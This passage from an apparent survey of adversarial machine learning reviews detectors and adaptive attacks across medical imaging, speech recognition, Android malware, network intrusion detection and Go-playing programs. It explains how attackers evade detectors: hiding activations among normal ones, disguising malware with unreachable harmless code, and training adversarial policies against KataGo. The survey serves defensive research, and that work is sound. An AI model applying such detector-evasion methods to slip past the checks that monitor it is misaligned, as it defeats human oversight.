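*Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2023) made a more direct comparison. It used ResNet-50 for both domains and set budgets at which the iterated attack fooled about 95% of images or more. These were 1 grey level for a different set of chest X-rays and 8 for CIFAR-10. Kernel density and LID both had an AUC of 100% on the X-rays, compared with 76.4% and 80.8% on CIFAR-10. The advantage on medical images therefore held in this experiment, even for LID.

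Ma and colleagues also report that a detector trained on one attack recognised the other three with an AUC of 100% on all three medical datasets. They trained the detector on adversarial versions of all the available images and then tested it on other attacks against the same images, which made the test easier. That may be why it did better on unfamiliar attacks than the activation detector did on the attack it had trained on. Only 107 skin images were set aside for testing detectors, which further weakens the skin results.

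None of these detectors used medical knowledge. Their success shows at most that some general-purpose detectors work well on medical images, and none of the attacks in the study were designed to evade the detector.

### Why ordinary attacks stand out

Ma and colleagues plotted which regions of an image most influenced the network's answer before and after an attack. In a photograph of a cat, the most influential region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In medical images, it moved from the lesion to regions unrelated to the diagnosis. They also found that a normal medical image activates only a small part of the network's deeper layers, so a disturbance elsewhere in those layers stands out. Normal photographs already activate much of the network, so the same attack is harder to detect in them.

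Yao and colleagues give a more general explanation, based on how attacks change the last hidden layer. The network multiplies each activation in that layer by one weight per class and adds up the results to get the class scores. Suppose there are two classes, "normal" and "pneumonia", and the attacker wants the network to answer "pneumonia". The attack then pushes each activation with a strength of

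(1 − p) × (weight for "pneumonia" − weight for "normal")

where p is the probability the network currently gives to pneumonia. The first factor is always positive and the weights are fixed, so the direction of the push never changes. If an activation has weights of 0.9 and −0.3, the attack pushes it up with a strength of 1.08 when p is 0.1, and still pushes it up, with a strength of 0.12, when p is 0.9. Over many steps the activation can reach values that normal images rarely produce.

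With more than two classes, this holds only for activations whose weight for the target class is at least as large as for any other class. Having only two classes might therefore make detection easier, whatever the images show. But Yao and colleagues also tested brain scans with four possible causes of bleeding, and most detectors had an AUC of 100% there too.

The proof also applies to natural photographs, so it cannot explain why attacks on medical images are easier to detect. The proposed explanation comes from a stress test that changed images by at most one grey level to raise or lower the network's average activations as far as possible. The activations moved much further for eye images and X-rays than for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. An ordinary attack on a medical image would therefore push activations further outside the normal range, making it easier to detect. But if activations are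 so easy to move, an attacker might also be able to move them into the range that a detector accepts as normal.

### Hiding an attack among normal activations

Yao and colleagues built an attack to do this, which they had first published in 2021. The attacker collects normal images of the target class and records their activations at every layer. At each layer, a statistical model (a Gaussian mixture) groups these activations into clusters, each with a centre μ and a spread C. The attack then runs as usual, but with a penalty added to its loss at every layer:

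(λ / 2) · (f − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f is the altered image's activations at that layer, μ and C belong to the cluster that f fits best, and λ is a weight. The penalty is a squared Mahalanobis distance, so the attack moves the image's activations towards the centre of a cluster of normal images while changing the diagnosis.

The attacker knew the classifier's weights but not which detector was in place. Such an attacker is stronger than an oblivious one, because the attack anticipates detectors that look for unusual activations, but weaker than one who can target the actual detector.

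The next table shows the percentage of adversarial examples that each detector caught when allowed to flag 10% of normal images. The attack is projected gradient descent with a budget of one grey level, run with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the attack still fooled the classifier on 99.5% of eye images, 90.9% of X-rays and all brain scans.

| Detector | Eye, ordinary | Eye, hidden | Chest, ordinary | Chest, hidden | Brain, ordinary | Brain, hidden |
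|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density | 98.6 | 13.2 | 100 | 50.5 | 100 | 23.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| LID | 98.6 | 35.5 | 100 | 1.5 | 100 | 23.1 |
| Support vector machine | 99.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 51.5 |
| Neural network | 100 | 8.2 | 100 | 0 | – | – |
| Bayesian uncertainty | 9.1 | 0 | 22.7 | 0 | 100 | 1.5 |

Flagging inputs at random would catch 10% of attacks, so 11 of the 17 results for hidden attacks are worse than chance. Kernel density performed best on the X-rays, but it missed half the attacks while flagging a tenth of normal images.

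Some of these failures would be easy to repair at first. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC on the hidden X-rays was 0.0%, so it rated every adversarial example as more normal than every real X-ray. A detector that also flagged unusually typical images would catch them all. The attacker could respond by stopping at an average distance from the centre, much as Carlini and Wagner's attack on kernel density stopped once an image's estimated density exceeded that of half the training data. Retraining the detectors in the table on hidden examples might also help, since they had trained only on ordinary attacks.

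The penalty worked against many detectors at once, while attacks aimed at a single detector were less versatile. On the eye images, an attack targeting kernel density reduced that detector's AUC to 51.6%, compared with 74.2% under the new attack, but left LID at 90.9% and the neural network at 95.0%. An attack targeting LID left even LID at 93.4%, compared with 78.3% under the new attack. This agrees with Athalye and colleagues' finding that an LID penalty is a poor way to evade LID.

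Attackers without the classifier's weights were less successful. Those who knew only the network's design and trained their own copy on the same data needed a budget of four grey levels, and their hidden attacks on the eye images changed the diagnosis 68% of the time. The Mahalanobis detector's AUC on those images still fell from 100% to 9.1%. On the X-rays, its AUC fell only from 95.4% to 85.9% with the same type of network, but from 89.2% to 8.6% with another type.

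### The advantage reverses

Yao and colleagues also ran the hidden attack on CIFAR-10, so their results can show whether medical images remain the easier domain once the attacker adapts. The table gives the AUC in per cent. The attack budget was 8 grey levels for CIFAR-10 and 1 for the X-rays.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, hidden | Chest, ordinary | Chest, hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
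| Kernel density | 76.4 | 30.1 | 100 | 71.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 91.4 | 82.7 | 100 | 0.0 |
| LID | 80.8 | 58.7 | 100 | 48.6 |
| Support vector machine | 96.9 | 87.9 | 100 | 16.7 |
| Neural network | 99.8 | 87.3 | 100 | 31.8 |

All five detectors did better on the X-rays against the ordinary attack, but four of them did worse on the X-rays against the hidden attack, even though the attacker had only an eighth of the budget. This fits the stress test, since activations that are easy to push out of the normal range are also easy to push back into it.

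Part of the difference may come from image size rather than medical content. The X-rays had 256 × 256 pixels with three colour values each, 64 times as many values as a CIFAR-10 image, and small changes to more values can add up to a larger effect. When Yao and colleagues halved the resolution of the brain scans in each dimension, their classifier became noticeably harder to fool. Comparing detection on natural photographs of the same size would separate the two explanations, but they used ImageNet only in the stress test.

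The detectors may still be useful for purposes other than security. Yao and colleagues pasted artificial lesions, which were not designed to evade detection, into eye images and X-rays. Using only the network's last layer, they measured the distance that their attack minimises. This distance separated the altered images from normal ones with an AUC of between 85% and 99.7%.

A hospital that installed one of these detectors because of its 100% AUC would therefore have good protection against standard attacks, but very little against an attacker who expected a detector. Ma and colleagues had anticipated this weakness, and suggested that an attack confined to diseased regions might produce activations that look normal. They also pointed out that imperceptible changes have little effect on a diagnosis when a doctor also examines the image.

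### A test based on the order of speech

Speech recognition offers more structure to work with. The system turns a sound wave into a sentence, and an attacker usually wants a particular sentence, such as a command to a voice assistant. Yang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Audio Adversarial Examples Using Temporal Dependency*, reasoned that an attack tuned to a whole recording might not work on part of it. Their detector works as follows:

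1. Transcribe the whole recording.
2. Transcribe only the first part of it, for example the first half.
3. Compare the second transcript with the same length of text from the start of the first.
4. Flag the recording if they differ by more than a threshold.

The main measure of the difference between the transcript of a recording's first half and the matching part of the full transcript was the word error rate. This is the number of words that have to be replaced, inserted or deleted, divided by the length of the reference text. One normal recording produced the transcript "then good bye said the rats and they went home". Its first half alone produced "then good bye said the raps", with one of six words wrong, an error rate of 17%. After an attack, another recording produced "hey google please cancel my medical appointment", but its first half produced "he goes cancer". All three words differ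 from the first three of the full transcript, so the error rate is 100%.

The recogniser, Mozilla's DeepSpeech, processes a recording in both directions, so its transcript of the first half can depend on sounds in the second half. The attack adjusted the sounds in both halves together. This is probably why removing the second half disrupts the attack, while ordinary speech is still recognised because the remaining words sound the same.

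Unlike the medical detectors, the speech detector is task-specific. It relies on inputs and outputs that unfold in the same order, so it has no direct equivalent for a photograph with a single label. It needs no adversarial examples for training, although someone has to choose its threshold. It doesn't suit very short recordings, and Yang and colleagues left it out of their tests on one-second commands.

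The detector was tested against an attack by Carlini and Wagner that optimises the sound wave so that it is transcribed as a chosen sentence. Its AUC was 0.936 on Common Voice, a collection of volunteers' recordings, and 0.930 on LibriSpeech, which comes from audiobooks. The AUC reached 0.969 when the detector used the first four-fifths of the recording and compared characters instead of words. A small neural network trained to tell normal recordings from adversarial ones had AUCs of only 0.712 and 0.645. The detector also caught every example from a separate attack that hides commands in songs. The tests were small, with 50 recordings from each speech collection and 25 songs.

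### The designers' adaptive attacks

Yang and colleagues took adaptive attacks seriously by the standards of 2018. They first tested three defences borrowed from image recognition, which round the sound wave's values, smooth the wave or reduce its sampling rate before transcription. Adaptive attacks succeeded against them 90% to 100% of the time.

They then tried three attacks on their own detector. The first altered only the part of the recording that the detector would transcribe separately, and succeeded 2% of the time. The second attacked the two parts separately and joined them, but the joined recording no longer produced the intended sentence.

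The third attack, the most dangerous, searched for a change that made the whole recording produce the target sentence and the first part produce the start of that sentence. When the attacker and the detector both used the first half of the recording, the detector's AUC fell to 0.607 for words and 0.518 for characters, close to chance. When the detector used the first two-thirds instead, the AUC was 0.957, because the attacker had designed the change for the first half.

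Yang and colleagues therefore recommended cutting each recording at a random point between 20% and 80% of the way through. Kerckhoffs' principle allows this randomness. They concluded that the random version appeared robust in all cases. However, preparing for more cuts clearly helped the attacker. The AUC was 0.889 against an attacker who had prepared for one cut and 0.785 against one who had prepared for three.

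### The re-evaluation

Tramèr and colleagues chose this detector for their 2020 re-evaluation because it was the only defence they had seen at three leading machine-learning conferences that did not concern image classification. They were wary of the original tests because the adaptive attack sometimes failed even though it had no limit on the size of the change. The same kind of failure had been a sign of a faulty search in the first adaptive attack on LID.

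Their attack had almost the same objective as Yang and colleagues' third one:

loss(whole recording, target sentence) + loss(first part, start of target sentence)

At each step, the attack sets a target transcript for the first part of the recording. It counts the characters in the current transcript of that part and takes that many from the start of the final target sentence. Taking them from the current transcript of the whole recording would make the two losses conflict, because that transcript keeps changing and may still be wrong.

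To handle the random cut, the attack had to succeed with cuts at 25%, 50% and 75% of the recording simultaneously, which was enough for the cuts in between as well. Whenever the attack produced the target sentence and completely fooled the detector, it tightened the limit on the change and continued.

The attack produced the target sentence and evaded the randomised detector every time. The median change was 46 of the 65,536 levels in 16-bit sound, compared with 41 without the detector, so the detector made the attacker's task about 12% harder. Tramèr and colleagues judged this no better than simple baselines such as rounding the sound wave. The domain knowledge therefore gave the defender almost no advantage against a fully informed attacker.

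They could not establish why the original attack had failed, since its code was not public. They suspected a mistake in the implementation, perhaps in how it gradually tightened the limit. This explanation is plausible because the two objectives are so similar. It would also mean a careful team with the right idea for an attack still overestimated its own defence.

The detector failed for much the same reason as the label rules for photographs of animals and vehicles. An attacker who controls one output can often control the others too. Tramèr and colleagues leave as an exercise a variant that transcribes the two halves separately and checks that they join to form the full transcript. This would constrain the second half as well as the first, but an attacker could add the check to the loss in the same way.

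### Using hearing and the voice

Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues (2021) knew about this re-evaluation when they wrote *WaveGuard*, which uses a different kind of domain knowledge. Their detector transcribes a recording, transforms the sound, transcribes it again and flags the recording if the two transcripts differ too much. Three of the five transformations they tried are general signal processing: rounding the wave's values, reducing its sampling rate, and filtering out very high and low frequencies.

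The other two use facts about speech. One converts the sound to a mel spectrogram, which records how loud each band of frequencies is over time, with the bands spaced to match human hearing. It then rebuilds the sound from this summary, estimating the details that the summary leaves out. The other, linear predictive coding, uses a simple model of the human voice. It treats each sample of the wave as a weighted sum of the previous 20 plus a remainder:

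x(n) = a₁ · x(n − 1) + … + a₂₀ · x(n − 20) + e(n)

The weights describe the shape of the speaker's vocal tract in a 25-millisecond window, and the remainder e(n) describes the source of the sound. The method keeps only the weights and rebuilds the speech using random noise as the source.

An attacker has to get both the original and the rebuilt sound transcribed as the target sentence. Rebuilding the sound removes much of the detail that listeners don't notice, so Hussain and colleagues expected successful attacks to need audible changes.

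The adaptive attacks on DeepSpeech used 100 recordings and assumed full knowledge of the detector. The table gives the AUC for each transformation under three limits on the change to the audio, measured on the same 16-bit scale. The last column gives the average change when the AUC had fallen below 0.5. Without a detector, fooling the recogniser took an average change of 81.

| Transformation | Oblivious attack | Adaptive, limit 500 | Adaptive, limit 1,000 | Adaptive, limit 4,000 | Change needed |
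|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 1.00 | 0.45 | – | – | 92 |
| Rounding | 0.99 | 0.11 | – | – | 215 |
| Lower sampling rate | 1.00 | 0.31 | – | – | 342 |
| Mel spectrogram | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.48 | 2,461 |
| Linear predictive coding | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.21 | 2,167 |

All five transformations detected the oblivious attack almost perfectly, but they differed clearly under the adaptive attacks. These attacks needed changes about 27 and 30 times as large against the two transformations based on speech as against an undefended recogniser, and at most about four times as large against the general ones. Because all five used the same detector, recordings and recogniser, this is unusually direct evidence that domain knowledge can help against an informed attacker.

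The evidence still depends on how good the attacks were. Hussain and colleagues first attacked linear predictive coding by crudely assuming that the transformation leaves gradients unchanged. The detector caught every example, even when the added noise was louder than the speech. The attack succeeded only after they wrote a version of the transformation with usable gradients, and the noise was then about an eighth of that size. Further improvements to the attack might lower the figures again.

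Some evidence suggests that it could. With the mel spectrogram and a limit of 500, the attack made the original recording produce the exact target sentence only 34% of the time, although a change of 81 was normally enough when there was no detector. The search apparently could not reliably meet two conditions at once with fixed, equal weights. Bryniarski and colleagues developed orthogonal steps to address this difficulty. The attack also tried to make both transcripts match the target exactly, although the detector tolerates differences of up to about a third of the characters.

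The advantage also depends on the attacker wanting to stay unnoticed. The added noise that defeated the two speech-based transformations was 15 to 17 decibels quieter than the speech, and most people would hear it. For comparison, background noise in a quiet room is about 31 decibels quieter than a person talking. Someone giving commands to a voice assistant while its owner is out doesn't need to hide the noise, and the two transformations also failed against that attacker.

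## Malware and network traffic, where the domain limits the attacker

The detectors imposed the checks on speech, so an attacker could add those checks to the attack's loss. Malware and network traffic are the best case for task-specific defences because attacks there face limits that would exist without any detector. A program that steals passwords must still steal them after the attacker disguises it, and a flood of packets must obey the network's protocols to reach its target.

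### Changing a program instead of a list of numbers

An attacker who has calculated new pixel values for an image already has the altered image. Malware is different because most detectors work on a summary of the program. DREBIN, an Android detector from 2014, records whether an app contains each of thousands of items, such as permissions, web addresses and calls to system functions. It adds up the learned weights of the items present and flags the app if the total is high enough. An attacker can easily work out which entries in this list to change, but then has to build a working app that produces those entries.

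Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, call changing the list a feature-space attack and changing the program a problem-space attack. A new system call may need parameters, supporting classes and libraries, which bring features of their own. The altered app's features are therefore

x + δ + η

where x is the original list, δ is the change the attacker wanted and η is the side effects. The side effects can raise or lower the detector's score, and the attacker usually can't calculate them exactly in advance.

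A realistic attack must also meet four conditions. The attacker needs a way to make the edits automatically, the program must keep its behaviour, the result must look plausible to an analyst, and the edits must survive automatic clean-up. An earlier attack by Grosse and colleagues added lines to an app's manifest, the file that lists its permissions and components, but Pierazzi and colleagues point out that a defender could remove these lines by looking for permissions the app never uses.

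Their own attack transplants code from harmless apps. They took the 500 features that the detector most strongly associated with harmless apps and, for each one, cut pieces of working code from real apps. They tested each piece in a minimal app to estimate its side effects. To disguise a malicious app, they insert the pieces that lower its score most, behind conditions that are always false but that code-analysis tools can't easily recognise as false. The inserted code never runs, so the app behaves as before.

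They tested the attack on DREBIN and on Sec-SVM, a hardened version that spreads its weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more features. DREBIN flagged 5,330 malicious test apps and Sec-SVM flagged 4,108. Excluding apps on which the tool crashed, every rebuilt app evaded the detector that had flagged it. Inserting the code usually took less than 100 seconds. Evading Sec-SVM required changing more features, but this made little difference to the finished apps' overall statistics, so counting changed features had overestimated how much the hardening helped.

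Having to keep the malware working did not protect these detectors, because the attacker left the malicious code unchanged. Both detectors treated harmless content as evidence that a sample was benign, and the attacker could add plenty of it.

### Detectors whose score can only rise

A defender can avoid this weakness by building a monotonic detector, one whose score never falls when an app gains a feature.

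Suppose an ordinary detector adds 2.0 points if an app sends text messages and 1.5 if it reads contacts, subtracts 1.0 for a common game library and 1.2 for a calendar screen, and flags any app that scores 2 or more. Malware that sends messages and reads contacts scores 3.5. Adding the library and the calendar screen lowers its score to 1.3, so it passes. A monotonic detector can't use negative weights. If it gives the two harmless features zero weight instead, nothing the attacker adds can bring the score below 3.5.

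The general proof is short. Let φ(z) be the features of program z, f the detector's score and t its threshold, and let z′ be the program after the attacker's edits. Assume that

- the edits never lower a feature, so φ(z) ≤ φ(z′) for every feature;
- the score never falls when features rise, so x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′);
- the detector flags the original program, so f(φ(z)) ≥ t.

Then f(φ(z′)) ≥ f(φ(z)) ≥ t, and the detector flags the altered program too.

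The proof does not limit the size of the perturbation, and it holds even if the attacker knows every weight. Randomized smoothing, by contrast, guarantees an unchanged prediction only within a certain distance of the input.

The first assumption depends on how the defender defines the features. If 10 of a program's 100 system calls involve encryption, adding 900 other calls leaves the count at 10 but cuts the share from 10% to 1%. A detector that uses the share is vulnerable to such additions even if its score is monotonic in that share. Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz (2025), in *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design*, warn that common features such as histograms have this problem. They also prove a converse, that every robust classifier can be rewritten as a monotonic one after a suitable change to its features, although the proof doesn't make the right features easy to find.

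### What monotonicity costs

A monotonic detector can't treat any feature as evidence that an app is harmless. For example, a messaging app and a fraudulent torch app may both send text messages. An ordinary detector can learn that this is normal for an app with a screen for writing messages. A monotonic detector can't use the screen this way, because the torch app's author could add the same screen.

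Íñigo Íncer and colleagues trained monotonic decision trees on Windows programs in 2018. The trees' detection rate fell by about 13%, which the researchers regarded as a trade-off for security. Pierazzi and colleagues add that such detectors produced many false positives and needed considerable manual work to choose features.

Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, measured how much performance Android malware detectors lose by being monotonic, and tried to reduce the loss. They traced part of it to detectors usually recording only a fixed list of features, in this case 10,000. If a harmless app has every listed feature that a malicious one has, a monotonic detector can't flag the malicious app without flagging the harmless one. By their count, this overlap affected 32% of malware with the fixed list, but 3% when the detector could use every text string that DREBIN's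 software extracts from an app.

Their detector, MalSets, therefore uses all the strings. A language model converts each string into a list of numbers, and a small network converts that list into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the largest value found in any string:

r_j = largest value of φ_j(s) over all strings s in the app

score = b + w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + w₂₀₀r₂₀₀, with no negative weights

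Adding a string can only raise a maximum or leave it unchanged, so it can't lower the score. Only the final weights need restricting, not the network that reads the strings. In an ordinary neural network, the attack still succeeded every time when only the output layer was restricted, because added features could lower the values passed to that layer.

The experiments used 224,965 apps from Google Play. Each detector trained on apps from 2021, then learned from 400 newly labelled apps a month. The results cover July 2022 to December 2024. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces of harmless code per app and, in the strongest attack, knew the whole model. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. For the "under attack" column, the attacker disguised every malicious app, and the detector could learn from the disguised apps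 that analysts labelled. The attack success rates come from a separate test in which the detector did not learn from disguised apps.

| Type of model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, under attack | Monotonic, with or without attack | Attack success on ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear (DREBIN) | 30.5% | 0.0% | 23.6% | 100% |
| Decision trees | 38.1% | 9.1% | 23.9% | 100% |
| Neural network | 37.5% | 17.4% | 13.1% | 100% |
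| Largest value over all strings (MalSets) | 48.1% | 36.7% | 38.4% | 96.5% |

No attack succeeded against any fully monotonic detector. All five attacks in the study only added features, so this result was certain in advance, and the proof is better evidence of robustness than the experiment. The experiment is more useful for measuring how much monotonicity reduces detection performance. MalSets had an F1 score about a fifth lower than its ordinary version's, while the monotonic neural network's score was almost two-thirds lower.

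An operator might still prefer the ordinary version of MalSets. It scored almost ten points higher than the monotonic version without attacks. When the attacker disguised every malicious app, it scored less than two points lower because it could learn from the disguised apps. The monotonic version had a clearer advantage when the attacker kept adding code until the detector was confident enough not to ask an analyst for a label, an attack under which the ordinary version scored 30.3%. Monotonicity is therefore most useful when attackers are common and careful, or when analysts can't label disguised apps quickly.

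### When the attacker can remove features

All these guarantees rest on the assumption that attackers can add features but not remove them. The assumption is reasonable for simple tools, because deleting code may break the malware. But a malware author can also rewrite code, or hide a system call so that the detector's software no longer finds it. The app still does the same damage, but a monotonic detector is designed to give it a lower score because it has fewer suspicious features.

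Herzog and colleagues exclude feature removal and obfuscation from their threat model, though they accept that both are feasible and cite Scano, Soi and colleagues' *DroidBreaker* (2026), a paper on practical attacks against Android detectors. Elsewhere they describe removing malicious features without breaking the malware as an open problem. Both statements can be true if attackers can hide some features but can't reliably hide all those that matter. How useful monotonicity is in practice depends largely on how many features attackers can hide, which the experiments didn't measure.

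Pierazzi and colleagues avoided obfuscating code because antivirus companies often classify programs as malicious simply for using obfuscation. If the detector counts signs of obfuscation as features, hiding one suspicious feature may add another. The defender would then have to show that the added suspicion always outweighs what the attacker hid, which the proof above doesn't establish.

The proof also covers only attacks on a detector that has already been trained. An attacker who can influence the training data could publish harmless apps with features typical of malware, so that the detector learns to give those features little weight. Herzog and colleagues leave such poisoning to future work.

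### Rules that connect the features of network traffic

Attackers face a different limit with network intrusion detectors. These detectors classify a connection from measurements such as its protocol, its service and the number of bytes sent, and many combinations of values are impossible. For example, a UDP connection can't have TCP control flags.

In *Adversarial Examples in Constrained Domains* (2020), Sheatsley, McDaniel and colleagues expected such rules to make detectors harder to fool. They tested this on two network traffic datasets, NSL-KDD and UNSW-NB15, using neural networks with accuracies of about 77% and 75%. They derived the rules from the training data, forbidding any pairing of protocol and feature that never appeared there.

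They then adapted the saliency map attack so that, after each change, it corrects any rule violation. If it switches a UDP connection's service to FTP, which works only over TCP, the correction changes the protocol to TCP and zeroes every feature that TCP doesn't allow.

The attack made the networks classify malicious traffic as harmless more than 95% of the time, about as often as similar attacks succeeded on images. In one run on NSL-KDD, it changed an average of about four features per connection. The detector had learned shortcuts, such as treating IRC chat traffic as harmless because attacks in the training data rarely used IRC. A single fixed set of changes could also work on many connections, and sometimes changing three features fooled the detector on more than 80% of them.

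These results show that the altered measurements were consistent, but not that the attacks still worked. For example, relabelling a flood of packets as IRC traffic may satisfy the rules but make the flood unusable. The researchers acknowledge this difficulty and didn't replay the altered connections on a network.

Instead, they tested how much freedom an attacker needs. They took 317 malicious connections that the model had classified correctly and confidently, and prevented the attack from changing randomly chosen features. Its success rate began to drop noticeably when it could change only about 12 of the 41 features, and was still just under 50% when it could change only five. This suggests that a real attacker might succeed even if many features had to stay fixed for the malicious connection to work. But randomly chosen features are an imperfect substitute for the ones a particular connection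 depends on, which may be the easiest to change.

### Learning the rules from data

A year later, an overlapping group reached an almost opposite conclusion in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues, 2021), arguing that constrained domains are naturally more robust than images. The group again used NSL-KDD, now reduced to 11 features, and added a dataset of phishing and legitimate websites described by 10 features.

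They learned the rules with an algorithm by Leslie Valiant, which starts with every rule of a certain form and deletes each one that a real example breaks. Suppose the data contain SSH and DNS connections over TCP, and DNS and NTP connections over UDP. The algorithm deletes the rule "the protocol is TCP or the service is NTP" because the DNS connection over UDP breaks it. It keeps the rule "the protocol is TCP, or the service is DNS or NTP", which forbids SSH over UDP. In the experiments, they used only the simplest form of rule, which gives the attacker the most freedom, and learned 5,330 rules for network traffic and 1,995 for websites. To preserve an attack's behaviour, they also kept each feature within the range seen for that type of attack.

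On both datasets, at least 60% of the examples produced by ordinary projected gradient descent violated the domain's rules after more than ten steps, and the share reached 82% at worst. The researchers then used a logic solver to repair the invalid examples by changing up to a fifth of their features. Enforcing the rules this way raised the model's accuracy under attack by as much as 34%, on the website data.

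That gain probably comes more from the attack's limits than from the rules. The solver couldn't repair about 40% of the website examples, and the researchers counted every unrepaired example as correctly classified. A system that discards impossible inputs would stop those examples, but one failed repair doesn't show that no valid adversarial example exists nearby.

Their own attack, the Constrained Saliency Projection, supports this reading. It changes one feature per step, so it breaks fewer rules. After ten steps, at most 10% of its examples were invalid, compared with nearly 60% for projected gradient descent, and the solver could repair almost all of them. In early trials, enforcing the rules at every step sometimes trapped the search in small regions around the original input. They avoided this by letting the attack cross forbidden regions and repairing the result afterwards.

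The learned rules could also serve as a detector, since only 1.7% of ordinary test connections and 0.45% of ordinary websites broke them. The detector would catch most examples from an attacker who ignored the rules but very few from one who used the constrained attack. The label rules for animals and vehicles had the same weakness. The two network studies are therefore easier to reconcile than their conclusions suggest, because rules about valid traffic hindered an unadapted attack but did much less against attacks designed to follow them.

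### Limits that stop an attack and limits that slow the search

Pierazzi and colleagues proved that an evasive program can exist only if some permitted combination of feature values evades the detector. A limit that rules out every such combination therefore stops the attack, whatever search method the attacker uses. If some combinations remain, the limit may still help, because there may be no working program with those features, but failed attacks can't prove that.

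In the network studies, attackers could obey protocol rules and still find many combinations of features that evaded detection. Attackers also had many ways to evade DREBIN while keeping their malware working, because harmless additions could outweigh the malicious code. Limiting attackers to additions did not protect DREBIN, but it does protect a monotonic detector, whose score never falls when features are added. Attackers who can only add features cannot hide any malware that such a detector already catches. The protection comes from designing the detector around the limit on the attacker.

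Another way to achieve this is to use features the attacker can't control. Gimenez and colleagues note that a detector can use any classifier if all its features are hard for the attacker to change. Freezing only some of the features isn't enough, since the attack on network traffic still worked about half the time with 36 of 41 frozen. The detector would have to ignore the other five or limit their influence, and it might then miss more of the ordinary attacks.

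Defenders also have to check that attackers can't change the features they treat as fixed. An attacker can usually lengthen round-trip time, the delay before a reply arrives, by waiting before replying, even if they can't make the network faster. Sheatsley and colleagues' 2020 paper nevertheless gives round-trip time as an example of something an attacker can't control. Waiting would make it easy to evade a detector that treated short delays as suspicious, but not one whose suspicion score only rose with the delay.

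## Go programs and language-model safeguards as narrow tasks

Limits on malware and network traffic protected a detector only when its designers built it around those limits. A narrow task might also be easy to protect simply because the model has fewer situations to get right. Researchers have tested this idea on programs that play the board game Go, and on safeguards that stop a language model from helping with one kind of harmful request. In both cases, attackers can submit anything the task allows instead of making a small change to a normal input.

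### Why Go should be easy to defend

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid, and a player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learned mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then examines possible continuations. More "visits" mean more searching before each move, which makes KataGo stronger.

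*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) described an adversary that beat KataGo but could be beaten by human amateurs. The adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures it. This "cyclic attack" won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move, and could still win when KataGo used 10 million. One of the researchers learned to play the attack without a computer's help. The resulting positions resemble adversarial examples because the rules of Go determine whether the ring can survive, and KataGo misjudges this.

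Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, argued that Go ought to favour the defender. The best programs play far better than any human, whereas image classifiers struggle to surpass people. An attacker can make only legal moves. Robustness also needn't reduce normal performance, since a move that refutes an attack is a good move. Finally, the defenders knew which weakness to fix, and people can easily explain that weakness to a novice.

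Go is also free of two problems that are often blamed when a defence fails. Its rules determine who has won, so no training label is wrong or ambiguous, and self-play can generate as many games as the available computers allow. If a narrow task were enough to make a model robust, Go programs should be robust.

Simple rules still allow a huge number of inputs. If an attacker has 200 legal moves on each of ten turns, there are about 10²³ possible sequences, before counting the opponent's replies. Self-play covers a tiny fraction of them, mostly those that two strong players would choose.

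### Three defences and the adversaries trained against them

Tseng and colleagues wanted a Go program that wouldn't make mistakes humans can easily correct, and that an adversary trained with little compute couldn't reliably beat. They tested three defences.

KataGo's developer had already begun the first defence in December 2022, by starting 0.08% of self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, from hand-written positions based on the cyclic attack. The second defence was nine rounds of adversarial training. In each round, the program learned to beat the latest adversary, then the adversary learned to beat the improved program. While the program was learning, it played 18% of its games against the adversary and the rest against itself.

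The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer. A convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, and that this method fails on large groups.

Tseng's group then trained new adversaries against each defended program. An adversary plays many games against a frozen copy of the program and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it uses the program's network to predict the replies. The attacker must be able to run the network on any position but doesn't need its weights or gradients, and so knows less than in a white-box attack. Most of the adversaries started as copies of earlier ones, which saved training time.

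The table shows how often the new adversaries won. The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study.

| Defence | Adversary's strategy | Defender's visits per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
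| Hand-written positions, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | Cyclic | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds, new adversary | Cyclic | 4,096 | 4% |
| Nine rounds, ninth-round adversary | Cyclic | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

Every defended program lost to a new adversary, often one trained with much less compute than the program. The new adversary that beat the nine-round program used less than 5% of that program's training compute, and the ninth-round adversary used 26%. Most of the attacks were still cyclic, with differences in the ring's size or the stones inside it that a human would barely notice.

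In the "gift" attack, which was new, KataGo gives away two stones as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. KataGo had trained under this rule, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves that the rule forbids. Giving KataGo exact information about the rules therefore didn't ensure that it would use them correctly.

The defences did help against attacks that stayed the same. The hand-trained KataGo never lost to the original cyclic adversary, and the nine-round program beat nearly all the adversaries it had trained against. The nine-round defence also made new attacks harder. The new adversary won only 4% of games against it at 4,096 visits, whereas the original attack won 97% against an undefended KataGo. But the ninth-round adversary won 42% at a much higher number of visits, which suggests that the defence looked robust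 partly because the new adversary had stopped improving.

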